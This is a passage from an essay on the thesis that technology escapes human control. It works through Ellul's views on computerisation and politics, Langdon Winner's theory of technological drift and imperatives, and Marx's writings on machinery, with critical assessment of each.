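In *Changer de révolution*, Ellul (1982) applied the convergence claim to the working class. Marx had expected the proletariat, the class that lives by selling its labour, to disappear under communism, but Ellul's subtitle describes it as inescapable. According to the Brazilian publisher's summary, Ellul replies that industrial society itself produces proletarians, and that a communist society will be industrial too. In his view, the Soviet revolution, the Chinese path and the industrialisation of poorer countries had together created a vast world proletariat, although the revolutionaries had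 promised an end to exploitation.

The book then becomes unusually hopeful for Ellul. He thought computerisation had opened the way to a revolution more radical than any in the twentieth century. The technology that had enslaved the proletarian might now help free him, by spreading work into smaller units and leaving people more free time.

When two French writers took this as a change of heart, Ellul replied in the foreword to *The Technological Bluff* (1988) that they had ignored half his argument, which was that the new techniques would do good only if society changed at the same time. He had in mind a revolutionary "socialism of liberty", which he distinguished sharply from modern socialism and communism. It drew on Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, the French advocate of workers' cooperatives and federations; Mikhail Bakunin, the Russian anarchist and Marx's rival; and Castoriadis. Society would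 also have to change how it paid people and shared out what it produced. New techniques made all this possible for the first time but could not bring it about, and the opportunity would last a few years at most. By October 1986, when he signed the foreword, Ellul thought the opportunity had gone and wrote that "it is now too late to change the course of technique."

Ellul insists that none of this altered his earlier analysis. That is hard to accept, because if computers would liberate people under one set of social relations and control them under another, then social relations determine much of what a technology does, as Marxists had argued all along. Ellul could reply that the exception was brief, and that people no longer had a choice once banks and ministries had built computers into their existing systems. That is plausible, but it turns the autonomy thesis into a claim about timing,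 in which people can direct a technology while it is new and lose that power as institutions come to depend on it.

His record on computers is another reason for caution about his deadlines. He admits that in 1977 he expected computing power to level off because the machines were already fast enough. He began a book on computers in 1978 but abandoned it after two hundred pages because he was always two years behind. *La « révolution numérique »* (2015), an article that applies Ellul's work to the digital revolution, gives some support to his view of the outcome. It finds that the revolution created new spaces of freedom at the cost of greater control over individuals, and gave liberating politics no solid basis.

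### Is "left precedent" the right name?

Most of Ellul's political life was on the left. In the 1930s he helped to launch the personalist movement, a group around the Catholic philosopher Emmanuel Mounier that rejected both individualism and collectivism. He demonstrated against the fascist leagues, took part in the Popular Front of 1936 and played a small role in support of the Spanish Republic. At the Liberation he hoped for a socialism of federations and cooperatives on Proudhon's lines. He had refused to become a judge because he would not serve capitalist society. When he campaigned against tourist development on the Atlantic coast in the 1970s, he said that he was attacking the three things he despised most, which were technique, bureaucracy and capitalism. (By technique he meant here the authority that technical experts claimed over other people's lives.)

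His anarchism came from the Bible more than from Bakunin. In a passage reproduced on the blog Pax on Both Houses (2014), he says that biblical teaching always contests political power and amounts to a kind of anarchism, though not the nineteenth-century kind. In practice this meant small groups and local action. He thought Christians should not use violence or propaganda, or try to calculate whether they would succeed. His anarchism also led him to criticize causes on every side. *Autopsy of Revolution* (1969), in a passage quoted on the anarchist site Autonomies (2023), lists socialism with money, the nation, work and the state among the myths from which revolution must free people.

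Other parts of his outlook are harder to place on the left. He accepted original sin, while Marx thought people were naturally inclined to be unselfish, and he distrusted the idea of progress. He was also right about some things that many on the French left got wrong. In *Jacques Ellul* (1995), an interview, one of his children remembers that well before the Khmer Rouge came to power, Ellul disputed his eldest son's belief that only a gentle communism could take hold in Cambodia, where the son lived.

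Ellul complains in *The Technological Bluff* that French readers labelled his first book on technique reactionary and so did not bother with the rest. He replies that being against technique would be as absurd as being against an avalanche or cancer, which is an odd comparison, since people do fight cancer. In *Jacques Ellul's Critique of Communism*, a set of online notes, formerlytomato finds the usual label of anti-communist too simple, because Ellul attacked much of the New Left but looked kindly on the Situationists, a small group of revolutionary artists and writers around Guy Debord.

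Winner is easier to place politically. He came to the subject through the Berkeley student movement and has argued for democratic control of technology for much of his career. Yet in *Autonomous Technology* he warns that ideas of this kind have also accompanied fascist thought. Two German examples are Oswald Spengler, a nationalist who despised the Weimar Republic and wrote in 1931 that man was becoming the slave of the machine, and Heidegger, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933.

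So "left precedent" describes the two men better than it describes the autonomy thesis. The thesis leaves open who suffers most when nobody steers technology and what people should defend against it. Ellul took his answers from Marx and the Bible, and readers with other commitments can accept the thesis and answer differently.

Writers with different politics have drawn on Ellul. Radical ecologists tend to add energy to his analysis. A reviewer for Slingshot, a radical newspaper, objects that Ellul's efficiency compares human work with human benefit and leaves out the fossil fuel that machines burn. The reviewer thinks that techniques would stop producing an inhuman society if that fuel ran out, which makes Ellul's system a temporary effect of cheap energy. An article on Mind Matters (2023), a website of the conservative Discovery Institute, quotes Ellul on how the state, once it takes hold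 of one technique, gradually draws in the rest. Its writer, who admits to not fully understanding the passage, applies it to federal officials who pressed social media companies to suppress political opinions. The English writer Paul Kingsnorth, who moved from environmental campaigning to Orthodox Christianity, draws on Ellul in *Against the Machine* (2025), which treats modern technology as a spiritual danger as well as an ecological one.

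Ellul's most notorious reader was Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician who killed three people with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. He kept *The Technological Society* in his cabin and said he had read it five times, according to KidzSearch's entry on Ellul. His manifesto shares Ellul's view that technology as a whole has escaped human direction, but he called for a revolution to destroy the industrial system and was willing to kill to publicise it, whereas Ellul rejected violence. Much of the manifesto attacks the left. Kaczynski warned his followers against any alliance with leftists because he thought they would never give up technology once they controlled it.

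## How did Winner turn the idea into a political theory?

Readers of Ellul tend either to accept his whole picture or to reject it. Winner wanted a version that people could argue about. Near the start of *Autonomous Technology*, he concedes that the idea that technology follows its own course is, on the surface, "patently bizarre", but he is interested in the fact that so many level-headed people have come to believe it. He treats their complaint as a symptom and looks for the ordinary processes that might produce it. The critic George Kateb had scoffed at the idea that machines would develop a will of their own. Winner thinks such criticism makes a great deal of sense, and admits that his own approach is one-sided.

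Winner borrows from Ellul selectively. He calls *The Technological Society* an elaborate hall of mirrors, because Ellul stretches technique to cover everything from skyscrapers to roller skating and treats anything that might oppose it, such as public opinion, as one more technique. Winner thinks we can learn from Ellul without making arguments that nothing could refute.

Winner also doubts some of Ellul's history. Ellul credited the ancient Greeks and the medieval Christians with holding technique back out of moral conviction. Winner agrees that their ideals did little to encourage invention, but he finds that actual cases of suppression had more ordinary motives. In 1578 the Council of Nuremberg destroyed a lathe belonging to the craftsman Hans Spaichl because he had arranged to sell it to a goldsmith. If people suppressed a technique to protect a trade, they presumably also developed techniques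 for profit, and Winner's theory leaves more room for such motives than Ellul's does.

### Drift

Winner describes most technical change as *technological drift*, in which many technologies, each developed for a narrow purpose, affect one another in ways that no person or institution has anticipated. Nobody controls the combined result, even though drivers still control their cars and managers still run their factories. He prefers this term to "determinism", which he thinks is too strong because it suggests a process moving towards a fixed end.

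People have long known that actions have unforeseen results. Winner quotes Solon of Athens on the danger in all action and Machiavelli on fortune as a river in flood, but he thinks the attitude to such results has changed in modern times. He writes that the unintended consequences of technology are "not *not* intended", meaning that planners don't aim at them but seldom try to prevent them either. Some were impossible to foresee, but others, such as the rising noise of cities, were easy to foresee, and nobody acted. Winner believes that people who launch an invention accept this neglect because they hope the invention will do more than they planned, and they call the accumulated surprises progress. He calls this a "voluntary determinism", which lasts as long as nobody insists on knowing the outcome early.

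Drift is a problem for a standard account of American democracy, developed by political scientists such as Robert Dahl, in which people notice when something threatens their interests, organise, and bargain with other groups. People who live near a new airport or whose details are in a new data bank may not discover that they have an interest until it is in place, and by then they can only ask for compensation. Winner calls this the politics of "barndoor closure". The usual remedy was to study the effects of new technologies in advance, which did not impress him. The National Academy of Sciences report that recommended such studies repeatedly assured readers that it was not meant to curb technology.

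The weakness of the idea is the word "nobody". Winner lists asbestos dust among the side effects of industry, many of which, he says, came as a genuine surprise to society. The danger did surprise most people, but company letters that emerged in American lawsuits in the late 1970s showed that asbestos executives had been keeping quiet about it since the 1930s. What the public experiences as drift may be something a manufacturer knows about and conceals.

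### The snowmobile

In Winner's most detailed example, nobody means any harm. It comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Lapps, now usually called the Skolt Sámi, who herded reindeer around Sevettijärvi in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher there began using a snowmobile on fishing trips. The herders, who had worked with skis and dogsleds, saw that it would be useful to them too. With snowmobiles they could do the yearly roundup in a single sweep.

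The Skolts chose only faster, more efficient herding, and the other changes followed from it. They no longer needed to stay close to the animals through the winter, so they stopped doing it, and the tame reindeer went wild. After that, only an organised party of snowmobiles could corral them. The herds shrank, possibly because the chase strained pregnant females. Families also needed cash to buy and maintain the machines, and many of those who ran short had to sell their animals and eventually gave up herding. Some former herders took jobs for wages, and others became unemployed, which their culture had never known. Successful families bought washing machines, telephones and chain saws, and within a few years a highly equal society had become a hierarchy.

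In Winner's summary, the Skolts knew exactly what they were doing and also "never knew what hit them". Pelto rejected both purely technical and purely cultural explanations, and stressed that some individuals were better equipped than others to adapt.

The growing wildness of the reindeer seems to have mattered most, because a family that had kept its dogs and skis could no longer have caught them. The case is a problem for anyone who explains all technical change by class power, since no ruling class among the Skolts had forced the snowmobile on the rest. But the changes had different causes, which Winner does not separate. The reindeer went wild because of the new way of herding, and would have done so even if the whole community had owned the machines in common. Poorer families dropped out because each had to buy its own machine, and common ownership might well have prevented that.

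### What a technology requires

Winner uses the term "technological imperative" for the requirements that a technology places on people. A snowmobile, for example, needs petrol, spare parts and somebody who can mend it. Winner distinguishes these requirements from side effects because people must meet them before the machine is any use. He defines technologies as "structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments", and adds that there is nothing occult about this demand.

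Some of a technology's requirements are instrumental, since an apparatus needs operators, procedures and other apparatus. Others are economic. A new technique can create a scarcity where none existed, and Winner points out that hearts were not scarce before surgeons learned to transplant them. The requirements then multiply. Cars need factories, garages, fuel and roads, and each of those has needs of its own. This is how commitments ordinarily work, and Winner compares having a technology to having a child.

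Over time the requirements acquire moral force. When a society uses electricity for almost everything, people who oppose the next power station look stupid, malicious or mad. Winner borrows the medical word *apraxia*, the inability to coordinate one's movements, for the breakdown that everyone fears, such as the 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States. He thinks this fear plays the same role in a technological society as fear of the war of all against all plays in Thomas Hobbes's philosophy, because people will put up with a good deal to avoid either one.

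Winner objects to cheerful talk of "interdependence" because a household depends on the electricity company, while losing one household would hardly affect the company. Large networks therefore give more power to the people near the centre than to those at the edge. A Marxist could accept all of this except Winner's explanation, which traces the inequality to how the network operates rather than to who owns it.

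An imperative of this kind is always conditional. Roads are necessary if people want to travel and have settled on cars. Winner's best answer is that the condition was usually settled before anyone now alive could take part. A commuter who lives ten miles from the nearest shop did not choose the layout of the suburb and cannot easily act as if it were different. This argument is strong for individuals but weaker for governments, which can build a railway.

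### When the means set the ends

In reverse adaptation, people change their ends as well as adding more means. The sociologist Robert K. Merton had already remarked that technique turns means into ends, so that know-how "takes on an ultimate value" (quoted by Mars Hill Audio). Winner's example is the speed-reading course, which treats a book as information to take in at so many words a minute. He contrasts this with Nietzsche, who advised readers to go for a walk and think over what they had read. Another example is the American college entrance test, which used multiple-choice questions because computers marked it. By the 1970s the testing body was worried that schools were neglecting writing because the test did not measure it.

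Winner then applies the idea to large organisations. A steelworks or a telephone network ties up enormous sums for years, so its managers need to avoid surprises. They plan, which means controlling whatever might disrupt the work, including suppliers, prices and labour. But the purposes the organisation is supposed to serve can also change without warning, since customers may want something else or a legislature may set new rules. Managers therefore have the same reason to control those purposes, and Winner describes five ways in which they do so.

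The most familiar is control of the market. Winner, following the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, says a large firm can buy up its suppliers, grow so big that smaller firms must accept its prices, or sign long contracts that fix prices and quantities in advance. Galbraith's examples included General Motors and US Steel. Customers, who were supposed to tell the firm what to make, then have much less say.

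Firms can deal with politics in much the same way. Railways, oil companies and public utilities have long dominated the commissions that were meant to regulate them. Winner thinks the best examples are public bodies, such as the US Army Corps of Engineers, which could practically write its own instructions.

In Winner's third pattern, an organization that has achieved its goal looks for a new one. After NASA, the American space agency, had put men on the moon, it needed another reason to exist, and its leaders proposed a space shuttle, new aircraft and missions to the planets. Winner sees the same argument behind all these proposals, that nobody should break up so fine a team: "Give the system something to do. Anything." He argues similarly that the country may not need a new bomber at first, but comes to need one because the manufacturer needs the contract and Los Angeles or Seattle needs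 the manufacturer.

Organisations also produce the needs they serve, mainly through advertising. Winner refuses to call these needs false, as some Marxists do, because a person who longs for an automatic garage-door opener really does long for it. He objects that the sellers do much to create this longing, so it can't serve as an independent check on them.

The fifth pattern is the crisis. An organisation that controls most of the information about its own field can announce a threat or shortage that only its own growth will cure. According to Winner, the US Department of Defense always had several such stories in preparation, and the method worked best when military establishments on two continents could each point to the other. Even when outsiders can see that a shortage is real, they lack the information to ask what caused it and whether there is another remedy. American power companies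 combined the last two patterns in the 1970s, when they advertised appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis.

### Systems or interests?

The obvious objection is that the five patterns describe corporations and government agencies pursuing their interests. A firm that buys its supplier wants secure profits. Officials who look for a new mission want to keep their jobs, and in 1971 the economist William Niskanen based a theory of bureaucracy on the assumption that they try to enlarge their budgets. Winner obscures these people by nearly always making "the system" the subject of his sentences, so that it seeks, discovers and propagates. He does say that human beings are present throughout, acting and thinking, and that he is describing the behaviour of the whole, but that doesn't explain why we need to refer to the whole.

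The patterns also do not depend on advanced technology. Cigarette companies sold a very simple product, yet they fought regulation and used advertising to attract new customers. The American charity now known as the March of Dimes was founded to fight polio. After a vaccine succeeded in the 1950s, its leaders took up birth defects instead of closing it, an example of Winner's third pattern.

Winner expects the Marxist objection that the patterns he describes merely show the ruling class at work. He answers that people of any class, whether their aims are proletarian or capitalist, will have to take much the same steps to maintain the systems they run. He presents his theory as a supplement to class analysis, not a replacement. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1986) is more generous to his critics and agrees that anyone who overlooks the social and economic forces behind technology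 will not get far. But he complains that some of them stop once they have found the power holders behind an invention, as if the invention itself did not matter.

Winner's answer works against a narrow Marxism. NASA and the Corps of Engineers have no shareholders, so profit for owners cannot be the whole explanation. It works less well against the broader objection, since public officials have interests too. Technology seems to add leverage. People can refuse a charity without harming themselves, but it is risky to refuse an electricity company that warns of blackouts. Interests explain why organisations try to set their own goals, and dependence on large systems helps to explain why they so often succeed. Winner suggested testing his view by working out how much of the American federal budget reflects freely chosen ends and how much reflects what existing systems require, but he did not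 attempt this.

### Technocracy without technocrats

Technocracy usually means rule by technical experts, so researchers testing whether it existed looked for the experts, and found mixed evidence. Winner thinks they were asking the wrong question. He replaces "Who governs?" with "What governs?", which he calls "the most crucial problem raised by the conjunction of politics and technics" in a passage reproduced in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*.

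Winner redefines technocracy by the kind of decisions people make, so it doesn't require rule by scientists. In his view, any intelligent person in high office with accurate information about the country's power stations, railways and defences will have to make certain decisions, whatever their training, class or party, because the alternative is a failure that nobody could accept. These decisions look like ordinary political realism. Senators can make them, and so can voters, who don't need to know engineering to understand what a closed factory would do to their town.

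Winner disagrees with Ellul about the state. Ellul expected every large technical system to end up under one central authority. Winner points out that organisations skilled in controlling their surroundings would resist this, and have the power to do so. He expects them to seek money and favourable laws from the state without surrendering control, so that they put pressure on the government rather than the reverse. Winner's forecast fits the American experience better than Ellul's.

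But the argument depends heavily on the words "have to". Winner gives the need for a growing electricity supply as an example of an imperative that politicians cannot refuse. When he was writing, American utilities were still planning for rapid growth in demand, and had ordered nuclear reactors to meet it. Demand then grew much more slowly, costs rose, and the companies cancelled more than a hundred of the reactors without catastrophe. The episode supports his suspicion that organisations exaggerate the needs they serve. But it counts against the idea that any intelligent person in office would have been forced to meet those needs, because the people who doubted the forecasts were intelligent too.

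### When nobody can answer for the result

A politician who understood the system well enough might resist an exaggerated need, but Winner thinks that understanding is becoming harder to gain. He describes two kinds of complexity. In the visible kind, people deal with so many offices, forms and specialists that they can't see how they all fit together. In the concealed kind, engineers have moved the complexity into electronic equipment, so that a bank's dealings look simple from outside. Concealment makes life easier for customers but leaves them less able to tell when something has gone wrong.

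The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that nobody needs to understand the whole, provided that policy changes in small steps and every important interest has some agency or group to defend it. Winner compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand and asks why there should not be a malicious hand as well. Modern cities, he says, are full of sensible improvements that have made one another worse. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects harmony to come automatically, but it doesn't show that a central planner who tried to understand the whole city would have done better.

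Winner's strongest cases come from war. In 1966 American analysts studied the bombing of North Vietnam and found that it had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support operations in the South. Intelligence staff had counted the bridges and railway lines destroyed, but had no way to relate these counts to the campaign's purpose. The analysts then recommended a new barrier of sensors and weapons, which they expected to need constant improvement because the enemy would learn to overcome it.

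The other military case is from August 1, 1914. Kaiser Wilhelm II had already ordered Germany to mobilise when he heard that Britain might keep France out of the war. He told General von Moltke, his chief of staff, to stop the advance in the west. Moltke answered, "it cannot be done". One of the forty army corps alone needed 6,010 railway cars, and the staff had spent a year on the timetable. Winner presents the Kaiser as a ruler unable to stop a machine he had started.

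But he also reports that the historian Barbara Tuchman, his source for the story, found evidence that the army could have changed the plan. The head of its railway division was so stung by Moltke's remark that after the war he wrote a book, full of charts, to prove that it could have been done. So the Kaiser was stopped by what a general told him about the trains, which he couldn't check, rather than by the trains themselves. This is still a loss of control, but it came from one man's dependence on another, much as Melman had warned.

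Responsibility can disappear in the same way. After American soldiers massacred civilians at My Lai in 1968, Lieutenant William Calley's lawyers argued that he was a minor figure in a vast organisation. His superiors said they had been too far away to know. Winner remarks that closeness and distance both served as excuses, which left everyone innocent "except the victims". A court martial did convict Calley of murder, but nobody else was convicted. Winner worries that organisations learn from such cases, and cites "plausible deniability", the practice of arranging in advance to keep damaging information from the people at the top.

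### Frankenstein's neglect

Winner's last chapter discusses Frankenstein, the story that critics of technology are often accused of repeating. Most people know it from films in which a mad scientist gives his creature a criminal's brain and the creature runs wild. In Mary Shelley's novel there is no criminal brain, and Victor Frankenstein runs out of the room in fright after bringing the creature to life. The creature is harmless at this point and tries to speak to him. Left alone, he learns language by listening to a family in a cottage, but they are terrified when he shows himself. When he meets Victor more than two years later, he asks him to do his duty as his maker and threatens revenge if he refuses. Victor agrees to build him a companion, then tears her apart before she is finished because he fears the two will have children.

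Winner reads *Frankenstein* as the story of something that its maker created "not in a context of sufficient care". Victor goes wrong by believing first that his invention will be perfect and later that he can do nothing about it. Winner thinks modern societies repeat both mistakes. They release new systems without providing for their place in human life, and later treat the results as inevitable.

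The parallel with Frankenstein is useful up to a point. It gives somebody a duty, whereas talk of runaway technology usually excuses everyone. But a motorway, unlike the creature, cannot say what it needs, so somebody else has to state its requirements, often the department that builds it. Victor also works alone, whereas Winner argues for most of the book that large systems have no single maker.

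### Technology as legislation

If there is no single maker, the duty has to fall on citizens. According to Winner, most reformers treat technology as a source of risks and costs that governments should predict, regulate and share out fairly. He does not object to this, but thinks that using a technology at all usually matters more than the rules for using it. Others, including the founders of free schools, communes and worker-run factories, had begun to see that technical arrangements themselves shape how people live. He sums up their insight as the claim that technology *is* legislation. A road system or a factory layout settles who meets whom, who gives orders and who must have a car as surely as a law could, but without a vote. Winner compares modern citizens to founding fathers who slept through the Philadelphia convention of 1787.

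From this Winner concludes that "different ideas of social and political life entail different technologies for their realization." This seems to conflict with his claim that everyone in power ends up taking the same steps. The two are consistent only if that claim applies just to rulers who keep the systems they inherit, a mistake he accuses Lenin of making. Rulers who rebuilt the systems might get a different society. On this reading, Winner is closer to Marxists who want new owners to redesign the machinery than to Ellul, who thought ownership hardly mattered.

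Winner lists some rules for better design. Ordinary people should be able to understand a technology and change it, it should not make them too dependent, and those who will live with it should help to plan it. He then calls such proposals utopian, because existing systems are already in place and nobody knows how to replace them.

Instead, he offers a way of finding out, which he calls *epistemological Luddism*. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. On Winner's account, they asked whether each new machine improved the product and the work. He wants to ask the same questions without breaking the machines. A group of people might agree to give up the car, the telephone or television for a time and note carefully what they missed. The staff of a school or public agency might disconnect some link in its organisation and study the confusion that followed.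 A society might decline to repair failing systems and see what it needed in their place. He rules out anything that would endanger life.

He thinks the last suggestion is the most important, but it is also the hardest to defend. If a city stops repairing its sewers, the rich can move or install their own, and the people who learn the most will be those with the least choice. Small voluntary experiments avoid this problem but reveal less. Ten families who give up their cars will learn about their own habits, but the roads, shops and their employers' hours won't change.

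The Covid lockdowns of 2020 were something like an unintended, large-scale version of Winner's experiment. Millions of office workers stopped commuting, and many discovered that they could do their jobs perfectly well from home, which was the kind of lesson Winner hoped people would learn. When the restrictions ended, many returned to the office anyway because their employers told them to.

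## Did Marx think machinery was out of control?

Employers could call their staff back after the lockdowns because they owned the offices and paid the wages, as a Marxist would have expected. But Marx's own descriptions of machinery often sound more like Ellul than like a theory about owners. He wrote of a machine with a soul, of a monster whose body fills whole factories, and of human products growing beyond human control. These phrases come from texts he wrote over more than twenty years. He published only the last of them, *Capital*, so it is the better guide to his settled view where they differ.

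### A power that must belong to somebody

Marx begins the *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844* by claiming that workers become poorer the more wealth they produce. Suppose a weaver makes cloth, and his employer sells it and spends part of the money on a faster loom. The weaver's past work has paid for a machine that belongs to his employer and sets the pace of his work. Marx says the product has become "a power on its own confronting him". He compares this to religion, in which people credit a god with their own powers and keep less for themselves.

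He then argues that this power must belong to another human being, because it cannot belong to the gods or to nature. If the work is a torment to the worker, it must give pleasure to somebody else. This argument overlooks the possibility that the power belongs to an arrangement that nobody inside it controls, including the people who benefit from it. Marx has a good reply about the cloth, because it has a legal owner. But a man can own the cloth in his own mill without controlling the pace at which every mill in the county has to run.

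Marx did not think that owners had designed the arrangement, either. Later in the same manuscript he calls private property a consequence of alienated labour, much as the gods are a consequence of human confusion, and adds that the two then reinforce each other. The capitalist's position therefore grows out of the way people work. The manuscript breaks off as Marx turns to the capitalist's point of view.

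A year or so later, in *The German Ideology*, Marx and Engels described human activity hardening into a power above us, "growing out of our control, thwarting our expectations". Winner thinks this sentence sums up much of the problem of autonomous technology, but Marx and Engels were writing about the division of labour. People specialise without having agreed to, one as a hunter and another as a fisherman, and each must stick to his occupation or lose his living. Their combined power then seems to come from outside them. For example, trade is only people exchanging products, yet it raises some nations and ruins others through supply and demand. In the end, Marx and Engels say, the power that enslaves people is the world market.

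They describe this power in terms as strong as any in Ellul, saying that it passes through its own stages independently of human will and even governs that will. But they expected it to dissolve once people abolished private property and regulated production in common. So Marx already had a theory of the market running out of control before he had studied machinery closely.

### The machine with a soul

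Marx wrote in detail about machinery in the winter of 1857–58, in the notebooks that editors later published as the *Grundrisse*. Readers usually call the pages on machinery the "Fragment on Machines". The title is not Marx's, as Martin Spence points out in *Marx against Marx*. Renato Solmi coined it for an Italian translation in 1964. Spence thinks it a poor choice because Marx was arguing that an automatic system of machinery was replacing separate machines.

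Marx says that with a hand tool, the result depends on the worker's skill. In the automatic factory, the machine has the skill and "a soul of its own in the mechanical laws acting through it". The worker watches over it and guards against interruptions. He does not know the science that makes it run, so he experiences that science only as a force in the machine.

Marx then says that capital did not simply take over the old tools but reshaped them into "a form adequate to capital". This suggests that a factory's design is shaped by its owners' purposes, and that new owners would have to change it. But he also says that machinery as such is not capital, just as gold would still be useful if it stopped being money, and that capitalism need not be the best social arrangement for using machinery. This suggests that new owners could keep much of it. The two remarks are compatible, since a building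 designed as a barracks can be used as a school, though perhaps not as well as one designed for teaching. Marx does not say how much he thought would have to change.

In the pages that follow, which MR Online (2019) reprints, Marx comes close to Ellul's idea of self-augmentation. He says that once capital has all the sciences at its service and existing machinery is powerful, invention "becomes a business". But he says most machinery arose another way, after employers had divided crafts into simpler and simpler operations until a mechanism could take over from the workers.

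In *Capital Volume One*, Marx describes how workshops used to make envelopes. One man folded the paper, another put on the gum, a third turned the flap and a fourth embossed the emblem. Then a single machine did all four jobs and made more than 3,000 envelopes an hour. The machine took over a sequence of tasks that employers had already laid down. An engineer looking only at the machine would see progress in folding and gumming, and might miss that employers had earlier divided the work so that an envelope-maker only folded.

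*Capital* also contains the "mechanical monster" and Marx's most direct answer to whether machinery controls people. He quotes two descriptions of the factory by Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who championed the factory system. In the first, many kinds of workers skilfully tend a system of machines. In the second, the factory is a vast automaton whose organs are both people and machines, all subordinate to a force that moves itself. Ure treated the two descriptions as equivalent, but Marx replies that the workers are in charge in the first and the automaton in the second. He says the first could apply to any large-scale use of machinery, while the second is characteristic of its use by capital.

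That is as much a promise about a future factory as a description of an existing one. Marx says that large-scale work needs some common regulation in any society, and that the employer's code of fines is only a "caricature" of it. Spinners who owned their mill together would still have to keep up with the spindles. They could slow the machines and go home earlier, which would matter a great deal, but the work might be just as dull.

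Elsewhere in the chapter Marx sounds as if he held the instrumental view. Economists had accused critics of the capitalist use of machinery of opposing machinery itself. Marx answers by imagining Bill Sikes, the murderer in *Oliver Twist*, telling a jury that the knife was to blame for the cut throat and asking whether they would abolish knives, which are so useful in surgery. The analogy relies on the same knife being useful to a surgeon, so it applies less well to the inventions that, as Marx reports in the same chapter, employers adopted purely to defeat strikes.

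### The man inside the chess player

Winner compares Marx's monster with E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which people live underground, dependent on a machine they no longer control. In both, he finds the idea that people put their own life into what they make, then meet it again as something foreign. He therefore credits Marx with the first coherent theory of autonomous technology, though he adds that the runaway machine is only an interlude in Marx's longer argument about class. Marx uses it to show how little power workers have over their own days.

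Winner thinks that Ellul and the German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse follow much of Marx's analysis but no longer need a master behind the machinery. He illustrates the difference with Poe's chess player, a mechanical figure at a desk. Wolfgang von Kempelen built it in 1770, and the showman Johann Maelzel later took it on tour. (Winner credits Maelzel with the design.) Poe's decisive argument that there was a man inside was that the figure sometimes lost, whereas he thought a true machine would always win. Winner says a modern Poe would find the desk empty, because a human being "would only gum up the works".

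Poe was right that a man was hidden inside the chess-playing machine, but he reasoned badly. He thought a true machine would always win, yet a chess computer loses to a stronger one. Arguments about who controls a factory need the same care. In 1844 Marx argued, roughly, that whoever benefits from an arrangement controls it, but people can benefit from things they don't control. Ellul sometimes seems to assume that an owner who faces constraints controls nothing, which doesn't follow either.

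The image also misrepresents Marx in one respect. The man inside the automaton chose every move and could have played a different game, but Marx did not think capitalists were free in that way.

### Hand-mills, steam-mills and what came first

Some readers take Marx for a technological determinist, whose theory does not need anyone to be in control of machinery. Their best evidence is his remark linking the hand-mill to feudal lords and the steam-mill to industrial capitalists. As Winner describes this reading, a change in the forces of production leads to a new division of labour, and with it to new forms of property, new classes and new ideas. Plans that go against the productive forces fail. Marx's example is Charlemagne, whose attempt to revive Roman forms of society came to nothing.

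Winner does not defend all of this. He thinks Marxism has done badly as a predictive science, and he notices that Marx sometimes describes a circle, in which machines increase the division of labour and the division of labour leads to more machines. He keeps the more modest claim that each generation inherits its productive forces without choosing them, and that these forces shape what people need. Few people thought of soap as a necessity until industry could make it in quantity. The claim is true, but it does not make technology special, because each generation also inherits laws and landlords it did not choose.

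G. A. Cohen gave the determinist reading its most careful defence in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He was answering the obvious objection that if capitalism speeds up invention, as Marx says it does, then the relations of production drive the productive forces, not the other way round. Cohen replied with a kind of explanation familiar from biology, such as that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. In the same way, he argued, a society has the relations of production it has because they help its productive forces grow, and it loses them when they no longer do. On this account, capitalism exists because it speeds up invention.

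Cohen's account needs a mechanism. In biology, natural selection explains why a helpful feature spreads. For societies, Cohen relied mostly on the fact that people are fairly rational and live with scarcity, so they have a reason to improve their tools. But the people with the power to change a society may have other reasons. A lord, for example, can often do better by taking more from his peasants than by helping them grow more.

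The history of mills gives little support to determinism, or to the idea that the hand-mill produced the feudal lord, because lords often opposed hand-mills. The French historian Marc Bloch showed that many medieval lords tried to suppress them so that peasants would have to pay to grind their corn at the lord's watermill. At St Albans, the abbot seized his tenants' millstones and paved his parlour with them.

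Marx's history of the steam-mill is also hard to reconcile with his slogan. He says in *Capital* that the steam engine existed from the late seventeenth century but caused no industrial revolution for about a hundred years. Inventors had to improve it when new spinning and weaving machines needed more power. In the *Grundrisse* he says that machinery comes into use only where masses of workers are already available for hire. In England, many of these workers were available because landowners had driven them off the land. On this evidence, a class with nothing to sell but its labour came before the steam-mill.

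The rival reading builds on such passages. In *Critical Constructivism*, the philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg finds it in Marx's chapters on cooperation. When many people work together, someone must coordinate them. In a capitalist firm, the coordinator also gains the power to keep the extra wealth that cooperation produces and to choose machines that preserve his position. Feenberg concludes that, for Marx, authoritarian management explains the design of machines, not the reverse.

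The history of the ribbon-loom, which Marx discusses at some length, is awkward for both readings. The loom wove several ribbons at once and needed little skill. According to a report Marx quotes, the mayor of Danzig was so afraid of the unemployment it would cause that he had the inventor secretly strangled or drowned. Leiden restricted the loom, Cologne banned it, Hamburg burned it in public, and the German emperor forbade it in 1685 and again in 1719. Saxony did not openly allow it until 1765, more than two centuries after the events in Danzig. A determinist can say that the loom was eventually accepted, but a theory of what technology makes inevitable should also account for two hundred years of failure. The other side has to explain why rulers who had good reason to keep the peace, and the power to burn looms, could not keep the loom out permanently.

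Marx seems to have believed both that the available technology limits which kinds of society are possible, and that class relations decide which technology people develop within those limits. In *Capital* he relies mostly on the second belief. He still held the first after his early writings, since he restated it in the preface of 1859, a year after writing the *Grundrisse*.

### What runs away is capital

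In an earlier chapter of *Capital Volume One*, Marx contrasts two ways of using money. A farmer sells corn for £3 and buys clothes with it, and the process ends there because he has the clothes he wanted. A merchant buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. He has the money he wanted, but £110 differs from £100 only in amount, so he has the same reason to buy and sell again. Buying in order to sell therefore has no natural end, and for Marx money becomes capital when people use it in this way.

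Marx describes this movement as if value were performing it. Value takes the form of money, then of goods, then of money again, and grows as it goes. He calls it an *automatisches Subjekt*, an automatic subject. The first English translation toned this down to "an automatically active character", which may be one reason English readers were slow to notice it. The capitalist is "capital personified", a person who adopts the aim of endless growth already present in the movement of money.

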